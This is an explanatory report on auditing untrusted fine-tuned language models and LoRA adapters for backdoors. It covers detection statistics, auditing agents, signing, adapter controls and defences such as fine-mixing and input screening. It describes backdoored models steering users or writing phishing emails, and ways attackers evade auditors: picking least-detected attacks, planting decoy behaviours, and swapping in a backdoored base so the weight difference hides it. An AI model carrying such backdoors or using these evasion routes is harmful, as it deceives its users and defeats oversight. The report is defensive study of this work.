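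Some of the agent's false alarms had a reasonable basis. For example, the Kashmiri model occasionally complied with harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers from a harmless model too, so better investigation doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms.

The ratio of 56 also applies only to an auditor who has the training data. Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model can question it and run a benchmark, but usually can't search the training data for a cipher or trigger to test. Questioning alone caught 1.4 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so a flag from questioning is almost no evidence of an attack. The standard benchmark did better, with a ratio of 19.

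### What silence is worth

A clean result is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the share of bad fine-tunes that the tool misses divided by the share of clean ones that it correctly passes:

(1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

The auditing agent misses 43.8 per cent of bad fine-tunes and clears 99 per cent of good ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 43.8/99, or 0.44. It lowers the probability that a fine-tune is bad from 1 per cent to 0.45 per cent. The oracle's flags are much weaker evidence than the agent's, but its clean results are stronger evidence because it misses only 6 per cent of bad fine-tunes. It clears 80 per cent of good ones, which gives a ratio of 6/80, or 0.075, and lowers the probability from 1 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

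| Bad fine-tunes beforehand | Oracle flags | Agent flags | Oracle finds nothing | Agent finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 36% | 0.08% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 34% | 86% | 0.8% | 4.7% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.55 per cent of the fine-tunes the agent passes are clean, but the figure would be 99 per cent for a tool that passed everything, because that is the share that were clean before any check. Similarly, in Axelsson's intrusion example, intrusions are so rare that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however bad the software is.

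The 1 per cent is only an illustration. An auditor has to estimate the real figure from what they know about the source, and it should be higher for an anonymous account that offers exactly the model a clinic needs than for a company with a reputation to lose. In the table, the same flag from the agent leads to a probability of 5 per cent in the first row and 86 per cent in the last, because the starting estimates differ.

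### When an opponent chose the model

These calculations use 56.2 per cent as the chance that the agent flags the bad fine-tune being audited. That figure is an average over attacks that researchers chose. It applies to a new fine-tune only if the attacker's choice resembles a random draw from those attacks, and an attacker has good reason to choose differently. Even without inventing a new attack, an attacker could pick the one that the auditing agent caught least often, which was training on number sequences.

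If an informed attacker cuts the detection rate to 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 90/99, and the probability falls only from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent. If the detection rate were 1 per cent, the same as the false positive rate, a clean result would leave the probability unchanged. If the detection rate were lower still, a clean result would make the fine-tune very slightly more suspicious.

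An auditor may face both careless and informed attackers. Suppose they are equally common, and the agent catches 56.2 per cent of the careless attackers' fine-tunes and 10 per cent of the informed attackers'. A clean result then lowers the probability that a fine-tune is bad from 1 per cent to 0.68 per cent. But two-thirds of the bad fine-tunes that pass come from informed attackers, up from half before screening, so the remaining ones are harder to catch with similar methods.

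A flag keeps more of its value under evasion than a clean result does. At a detection rate of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a flag still has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability from 1 to 9 per cent. The attacker can lower the detection rate, but the false positive rate depends on honest publishers, who may change it only unintentionally, as with the different learning rate that caused Khilar's false alarms.

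The auditor should therefore choose a detection rate based on whether someone may be trying to evade the tool. When a company checks its own fine-tunes for accidental side effects, nobody is trying to evade detection, so rates from ordinary tests may be roughly right if the test models resemble the company's own. For a stranger's fine-tune, the auditor should trust a clean result only as far as the tool's performance against the best known attack justifies. If nobody has tested the tool against an informed attacker, the safest assumption is that a clean result is no evidence that the fine-tune is harmless.

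### Why ten answers are not ten pieces of evidence

It is tempting to run a tool several times and multiply the likelihood ratios. Two flags from the oracle would then have a ratio of 4.7 × 4.7, or 22, and would raise 1 per cent to 18 per cent. But the correct formula for two reports, R₁ and R₂, is

P(R₁ | bad) / P(R₁ | clean) × P(R₂ | R₁, bad) / P(R₂ | R₁, clean)

The second fraction depends on how surprising the second report is to someone who has already seen the first. A detector that does the same arithmetic on the same file always gives the same score, so both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the second flag adds no evidence.

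Describers are less extreme, because they sample their answers and an auditor can vary the question. But all the answers come from the same describer, with the same tendencies, applied to the same fine-tune, so treating them as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. One answer that mentions sandbagging has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 if the rates are 33.0 and 15.8 per cent, as they were for an introspection adapter. If ten such answers were treated as independent, their combined ratio would be nearly 1,600, which would raise a prior probability of 1 per cent to 94 per cent.

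Research on AI judges gives some idea of the size of the error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges, built from five language models with two styles of prompt, which of two responses was better. They then measured how strongly the judges' mistakes were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

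independent judges. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is less than five independent judges in this case, however many more judges with the same correlation join the panel.

More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models. This suggests that training a second copy of a describer would add little. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones helped more, because the two groups made different mistakes.

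Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Neither study tested describers, but repeated answers from one describer probably share even more errors than answers from different models do.

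### Consistent answers and systematic bias

There is a respectable argument that repeating a measurement with the same instrument can be better than using a new one. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. They proved that a second positive report from the same instrument is stronger evidence than one from an independent instrument whenever

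(1 − r)(1 − a) > 1/2

Suppose an instrument is reliable with probability r = 0.2 and otherwise reports at random, giving a positive report with probability a = 0.1. Two positive reports on a directly testable claim then have a likelihood ratio of 26 if they come from one instrument and about 12 if they come from two independent ones. The ratio is higher for one instrument because a randomiser would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is a sign that the instrument works.

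Applied to describers, this would mean that a strange and specific report deserves more trust if it keeps recurring. But this assumes that an unreliable source answers at random. Introspection adapters tend to invent behaviours from their own training set, so the same invention can appear for many different fine-tunes. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomiser with a systematically biased source and found that independent sources were then better after all. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* makes a different criticism of Bovens and Hartmann's original model, which is that even good instruments make occasional errors, so a very long run of identical reports should look suspicious, but in the model it never does.

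An auditor can tell which case applies by running the same describer on fine-tunes known to be clean. If it gives the same report about many of them, its consistency is not evidence that the report is correct. The describer in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* mentioned "book" in 40 per cent of its descriptions of unrelated fine-tunes, so a mention of "book" has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, even if the describer always mentions "book" for the right fine-tune.

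### From answers to models

Researchers often report how many of a describer's answers are correct, but an auditor has to judge a whole model. Combining many answers can greatly raise the success rate, as it did for Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter on the cipher models.

The rule for combining answers also affects the false positive rate, which studies of describers report less often. Suppose a describer mentions a certain kind of harm in 15 per cent of its answers about bad models and 3 per cent of its answers about clean ones. The auditor asks 20 questions, and we assume for simplicity that the answers about each model are independent.

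| Rule for flagging a model | Bad models flagged | Clean models flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only answer mentions harm | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| At least 1 of 20 answers does | 96% | 46% | 2.1 |
| At least 3 of 20 answers do | 60% | 2% | 28 |

When any one correct answer counts as a success, the describer catches 96 per cent of bad models. But nearly half the clean models also produce at least one false report, so a flag under this rule is weaker evidence than a single answer. Requiring three mentions catches fewer bad models but makes a flag much more informative.

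The result changes if the answers aren't independent. The same 15 per cent could come from a describer that always reports the harm in 15 per cent of bad models and never in the rest, and does the same for 3 per cent of clean models. All three rules would then have a ratio of 5, and the other 19 questions would add no information. Real describers fall somewhere between these two cases, so an auditor needs both error rates for whole models, measured with the same rule and number of questions.

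Egler and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their 160 audits of attacks cover only eight fine-tunes, and the detection rate varied a good deal between attacks. They did find that comparing audits helps. In one version, another agent read the results of ten separate audits and then investigated for itself. Using only the training data and questions to the models, it caught 49.4 per cent of attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6 per cent. The gain may come partly from the extra investigation, so it doesn't show that reading ten audits would have been enough without it.

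### Why a claim is worth more than a score

An auditor can test a specific claim and may get much stronger evidence than the report provided, whereas a score gives only a probability and no obvious next step.

Khilar's method produces a score and also identifies the vocabulary token that stands out most in the weight difference. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, that token was "ledger". In tests on ordinary backdoors in two base models, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 cases. Khilar points out that an auditor who has one word of the trigger can try the obvious phrases and confirm the backdoor in minutes.

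The name of a suggested trigger proves nothing by itself, since some token will rank first for a clean model too. Suppose that a flag as weak as the oracle's puts the probability that a model is bad at 4.5 per cent, and that it comes with a suggested trigger. Suppose also that trying the trigger produces bad behaviour in 90 per cent of bad models and 0.1 per cent of clean ones. Bad behaviour in this test has a likelihood ratio of 900 and raises the probability to 98 per cent, while its absence lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a fairly unreliable describer can still be useful if it suggests the right test often enough to be worth the effort.

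Egler and colleagues' agent worked similarly. In one audit, it noticed an instruction in the training data that told the model to discuss safety policy and then answer anyway. It gave that instruction to both the original and fine-tuned models and asked for help with a phishing email. The original model refused, while the fine-tuned one wrote the email. If the original had also complied, the test wouldn't have shown that the fine-tuning was responsible.

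A vague report such as "I sometimes give one-sided advice" is hard to check by testing the model, because almost any model will do so eventually. A failed test isn't always conclusive either. The auditor may have tried the wrong version of a trigger, or the report may describe something the fine-tuned model learned but no longer does. Khilar's method correctly named the trigger of one model whose backdoor had stopped working.

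### Decoys and the cost of evasion

An attacker could waste the time auditors spend testing claims by making a describer produce false reports, or true reports about harmless habits. This objection is serious because auditors already have many mistaken reports to check. At the rates above, they would investigate 22 fine-tunes for every bad one the oracle found, and nearly three for every bad one the agent found.

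A low hit rate can still be acceptable. If a check costs $100 and reliably prevents a loss of $10,000, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a bad fine-tune is above 1 per cent, and even the oracle's flags indicate a higher probability than that. Automated checks can be much cheaper. Egler and colleagues paid about $1 per audit with the simpler tools, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, though they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

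Decoys do the most damage when the auditor confirms one and stops looking. But a confirmed habit, such as slipping French phrases into answers, is also evidence about the publisher's intent. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often honest and malicious publishers release models with such a habit. If attackers plant odd habits as decoys and honest publishers rarely release models with them, confirming one should make the auditor more suspicious.

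These tools may still be useful if evading them takes a lot of resources or weakens the attack, because some attackers will then give up and others will do less harm. The evidence that evasion hinders attackers is mixed. Kabra and colleagues' faint backdoors were harder to find with simple statistics, but they worked less reliably. Khilar found that one kind of evasion destroyed the backdoor in half of the models, while another had no downside for the attacker.

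Where evasion is difficult, the prospect of an audit can lower the base rate of bad fine-tunes by deterring some attackers. If a third of attackers gave up because they expected an audit, the share of bad fine-tunes would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent, which would also benefit people who never use the tool. But a clean result would not become more convincing, because the remaining attackers would be those willing to make the effort to evade detection.

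## What else should an audit of an untrusted fine-tune rest on?

Weight-reading tools make mistakes, so an auditor also needs other evidence, such as where the fine-tune came from, what data it was trained on and how the model behaves. Who controlled the weights mainly determines how much of this evidence the auditor can get.

### When a provider runs the training

A provider that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data knows that nobody altered the weights to evade a describer, because its own training run made every change. The provider can also use one describer for every fine-tune of the same base model, which is useful if it trains thousands of them.

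A malicious customer can still choose training examples to mislead the describer. The provider has the training data and both the original and fine-tuned models, so it should examine these as well as the describer's answers, as auditing agents do. It should also keep those answers private so that customers can't learn by trial and error what gets past the describer.

If the provider got the base model from somebody else, the base could already contain a backdoor, and describers are poor at reporting behaviour that was there before the fine-tuning. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that a malicious or compromised insider could also alter a model between the end of training and its release. The provider can guard against this by computing and signing a cryptographic hash of the weights as soon as training ends. A hash is a short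 code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the hash is unchanged when the audit starts and when the model goes live, the describer examined the weights that customers will use.

### When a firm downloads the weights

A firm that downloads a fine-tune should first get the base model from a source it trusts, normally the original developer. Suppose the true base is W, and a dishonest publisher supplies a "base" W + D, where D is a backdoor, along with a fine-tune W + D + T, where T is the ordinary task. The difference between the two files is

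(W + D + T) − (W + D) = T

The backdoor has cancelled out, and even a perfect reading of the difference would find only the harmless task.

The firm should also ask for the adapter instead of a complete model. It can then add the adapter to its own copy of the base, so the vendor controls only the adapter. A vendor who trained with LoRA already has this file and can easily supply it. A vendor who offers only a complete model may have an innocent reason, but the firm then has to consider that somebody may have rearranged the weights to defeat a describer.

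A describer is worth running only after that. If it reports something harmful, the firm can test the model's behaviour for it, but a report that mentions no harm is hardly any evidence of safety here. The firm can also try a list of possible trigger phrases. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a detector of this kind worked on other base models without retuning, unlike the paper's weight-based detector.

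### A worked case: the patient-intake model

Suppose a clinic is considering an adapter for interviewing patients before they see a doctor. The clinic adds it to a trusted copy of the base model, runs a describer and collects 50 answers. Seven are variations of "I encourage patients with headaches to ask about a particular medicine". The rest are scattered over many topics. The figures are invented.

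The clinic first checks whether the describer gives the same report for every intake model. It trains a small intake adapter on its own examples and runs the describer on it with the same questions. Only one of the 50 answers mentions medicines, so the report seems specific to the vendor's adapter.

The report doesn't name the medicine, and describers often get details wrong even when they get the subject right. The clinic therefore starts with an exploratory test. It writes case sheets for 60 imaginary patients with various complaints, has another language model play each patient, and lists every medicine the vendor's model mentions. One migraine drug, Drug A, comes up unusually often with headache patients.

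That isn't enough for a conclusion, because anyone who compares dozens of medicines and complaints will find some odd combination by chance. The clinic now writes down a single prediction and tests it on 400 new case sheets. It predicts that the vendor's model names Drug A to headache patients more often than other models do. Three models interview the same patients with the same instructions and settings, and the person who marks the transcripts doesn't know which model produced each one.

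| Model | Names Drug A to headache patients | Names Drug A to other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fine-tune | 62 of 200 (31%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Base model | 8 of 200 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Clinic's own intake fine-tune | 10 of 200 (5%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |

The base model shows how often Drug A comes up without any fine-tuning. The clinic's own fine-tune is the more important comparison, because training any model to interview patients might make it talk more about medicines. The vendor's model names the drug to headache patients 26 percentage points more often than the clinic's does, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 33 points. The two models hardly differ with other patients, which fits the describer's report.

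The clinic should reject the adapter, even without proof that the vendor did this on purpose. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts learned from training data without anyone planting them. The vendor may have trained on transcripts from a hospital that prescribes a lot of Drug A. Either way, the model is unsuitable for intake. Filtering out the drug's name would be a poor solution, because anyone who planted this behaviour may have planted others.

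Now suppose the vendor's model had never named Drug A to the 200 headache patients. The clinic could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for such patients is below about 1.5 per cent. But it would have learned nothing about patients who mention a trigger that wasn't in any of the case sheets. It could try a few variations, such as other languages or longer conversations, up to a limit set in advance. If those also turned up nothing, its decision would depend on whether it could safely use a stranger's adapter without knowing what is in it.

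### Signed records of origin

A digital signature lets a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. The publisher lists every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, with a hash for each, and signs the list with a private key. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

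CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: integrity claims about a model's hash, provenance claims about the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims about attributes such as a test score. For the clinic, the most valuable is the original developer's integrity claim about the base model, because it shows that the reference copy is genuine.

A signature on the fine-tune gives less assurance. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the vendor has to sign the new model, and the signature is valid whether or not that model has a backdoor. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Signing does make the vendor answerable for what it signed, because customers know whom to stop trusting if a provenance claim turns out to be false. That matters to a company with a reputation to protect, but not much to an anonymous account that can start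 again under another name.

CoSAI would also let third parties sign claims about someone else's model. An auditor could use this to publish a describer's report with the hash of the exact file the describer examined, so nobody could pass off the report as covering a different version.

Some model hubs have begun to adopt signing. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) worked with Google's hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their developers upload them. Signing at upload protects a model from then on, but can't show that the uploaded model matches what came out of training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible.

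### Retraining and restricting the model

If the vendor will share the training data, the firm can inspect it and train its own adapter on a trusted base. This discards anything the vendor did to the weights directly, which puts the firm in the provider's position. The data can still be harmful, and inspection may miss this, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed with harmful data that passed an automatic screen. But the vendor would have to put the harm into examples that someone will read. For a small adapter, training is probably cheaper than a thorough audit.

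A firm can also limit the damage that a backdoor could do. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running AI models, recommends several controls for adapters:

- Store approved adapters in a private registry and identify each one by its hash, since a name such as "latest" can refer to a different file tomorrow.
- Load approved adapters when the server starts, and don't let anyone add others while it is running.
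- Restrict which programs can send requests to the model.
- Before release, test the adapter on prompts that contain confidential-looking material or that should not make the model use any tools.
- Keep a signed record of who trained the adapter, on which base model and with what data.

These controls mostly ensure that the firm runs the adapter it approved. They don't make that adapter safe. Red Hat's example network rule, for instance, covers only incoming requests, so a firm that fears a model might send data out also has to restrict the model's outgoing connections and tools. An intake model needs neither email nor web access, and without them a backdoor can't email patient records to anyone. Steering is much harder to prevent this way, because the model's job is to talk to patients. The clinic could have the model ask questions from an approved list and leave all advice to staff, but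 it would then lose some of the benefit of using a language model.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

Some treatments are meant to weaken any backdoor in a fine-tune without first locating it. Sun and colleagues tried three on a Llama-2-7B adapter that labels film reviews. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the adapter further on clean examples. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of good and bad answers. The third, fine-mixing, combines the suspect weights with those of the original model and then trains on clean examples.

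| Treatment | Backdoor success | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

A model with no backdoor gives the attacker's answer on 4.6 per cent of triggered inputs through ordinary mistakes. Fine-mixing therefore left the rate only 2.6 percentage points above that baseline, and it reduced accuracy by less than one point. DPO removed the backdoor completely but left the adapter's accuracy close to what guessing between positive and negative would achieve, which is about half. The adapter's backdoor success rate is also lower than a clean model's, so it may have learned to avoid the attacker's answer even where that answer was correct.

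Fine-mixing looks excellent here, but this is one task with a very simple backdoor. Results for further training vary widely between studies. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested adapters for maths problems with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. On average, the backdoors worked on 74 to 78 per cent of triggered requests before further training on clean data, depending on the base model, and on 73 to 79 per cent afterwards. That training took only 49 seconds on one of the models, so it may have been too light to make a difference.

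Their own method leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it runs. It compares the average state on harmful prompts with the average on harmless ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal, and does this for the base model both with and without the adapter. In each of the last eight layers, the state h then becomes

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the refusal direction of the trusted base, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. Both have length 1. The patch pushes the model towards refusing, whether or not a trigger is present. Building it takes less than 20 seconds.

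This lowered the average backdoor success to between 39 and 50 per cent and maths accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. It did less well on adapters for common-sense questions, and on Mistral it only lowered backdoor success from 79 to 71 per cent. Huo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the patch and trained the adapter to resist it. The patch then reduced backdoor success by 21.5 per cent in relative terms instead of 55.6 per cent, and the backdoors still worked on about 62 per cent of triggered requests. A clinic could not rely on a defence that leaves most attacks working. The patch would probably do nothing about Drug A either, because it works by restoring refusals and a model has no reason to refuse a question about headaches.

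### Screening each input instead

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use an adapter that might have a backdoor. The method leaves the adapter unchanged and tries to reject inputs that contain a trigger. It assumes a trusted base model and needs access to the adapter's internal activity.

An adapter's A matrix turns each token's internal state into a short list of numbers, one for each rank. LoRAScan measures the size of that list at every token, and for each matrix that the adapter modifies it computes

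s = M × ln(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest size at any token in the input and m is the average. The score is high when the activity is both strong and confined to a few tokens. With a peak of 10 and an average of 1, it is about 24. With the same peak and an average of 5, it is only about 11.

Before using the adapter, the auditor runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and keeps the 5 per cent of matrices whose scores vary least. When a new input arrives, LoRAScan compares its scores at those matrices with the usual ones and rejects the input if the average is far too high. Monitoring only these matrices caught 98.5 per cent of triggered inputs, compared with 81 per cent when monitoring all of them.

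That result comes from 75 adapters on five base models. LoRAScan took about 30 milliseconds per input and let through 96.6 per cent of clean inputs. At that rate, a clinic whose patients sent 1,000 harmless messages a day would have about 34 rejected, which is tolerable if a receptionist can deal with them. A false alarm from a detector like PEFTGuard can lead the firm to reject a whole adapter that is clean.

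Obidov and colleagues compared this with further training on clean data, which worked much better than in Huo and colleagues' study, lowering the average rate of backdoor behaviour on triggered inputs from 97 to 9 per cent. But it sometimes damaged the model. After this training, one Llama 3 model's rate of compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger rose from 3 to 52 per cent. So a firm that treats an adapter has to repeat its safety tests afterwards, including those that don't involve triggers.

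LoRAScan has the best figures of these methods, but Obidov and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it, and they acknowledge that someone could train an adapter to avoid the spikes. Their benchmark also used specific words and phrases as triggers. In the clinic's case, the trigger is a patient describing a headache, which people do in many ways, and it isn't clear that this would produce a spike. Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI programme that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely, and these newer results don't change that.

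### What model hubs scan for

Hugging Face checks uploaded models for a different problem, malicious code hidden in the files. Some formats for storing weights, notably Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs when a user loads the model. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through a malware scanner whenever somebody changes a repository, and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. Several outside companies also scan files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the security company JFrog that looks for such code and analyses whether it is malicious, because code in a model file is often harmless.

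*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository of supposed LoRA weights. Loading its files ran commands on the user's computer, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A firm should therefore prefer formats that can't contain code, and open unfamiliar files only on an isolated machine.

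None of this scanning covers what a model has learned. When VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on Hugging Face, it mentioned hidden backdoors among the risks of AI, but the specialised tools it listed look for risky code and unsafe loading. An adapter that steers patients towards Drug A would pass because it contains only numbers. A user who sees its "ok" badge might easily think somebody had checked the model's behaviour.

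### What official guidance asks for

The main official guidance on this subject comes from national cybersecurity agencies and is not legally binding. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published it in October 2025 with agencies from five other countries, and Japan and South Korea had joined by the March 2026 revision. In the New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the agencies warn that a pre-trained model can arrive already compromised, and suggest that customers use the guidance to decide what to ask a vendor. For a fine-tune, a customer could reasonably ask which base model the vendor used, whether the adapter is available separately, and whether they may see the training data.

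A summary of the revision, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists three main additions: organisations should revise their risk management when they adopt AI, quarantine and test data before using it internally, and test models to verify that they behave as expected. None of these involves examining weights. Model testing is closest to an audit, but it concerns performance, and a backdoored model performs as expected until somebody uses the trigger.

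In the TrojAI report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues discuss weight reading as a detection method but don't ask organisations to do it themselves. They advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering while the model runs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also recommend that a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use. Leaving weight reading out of this advice is reasonable because the programme's weight-based detectors performed poorly on large models.
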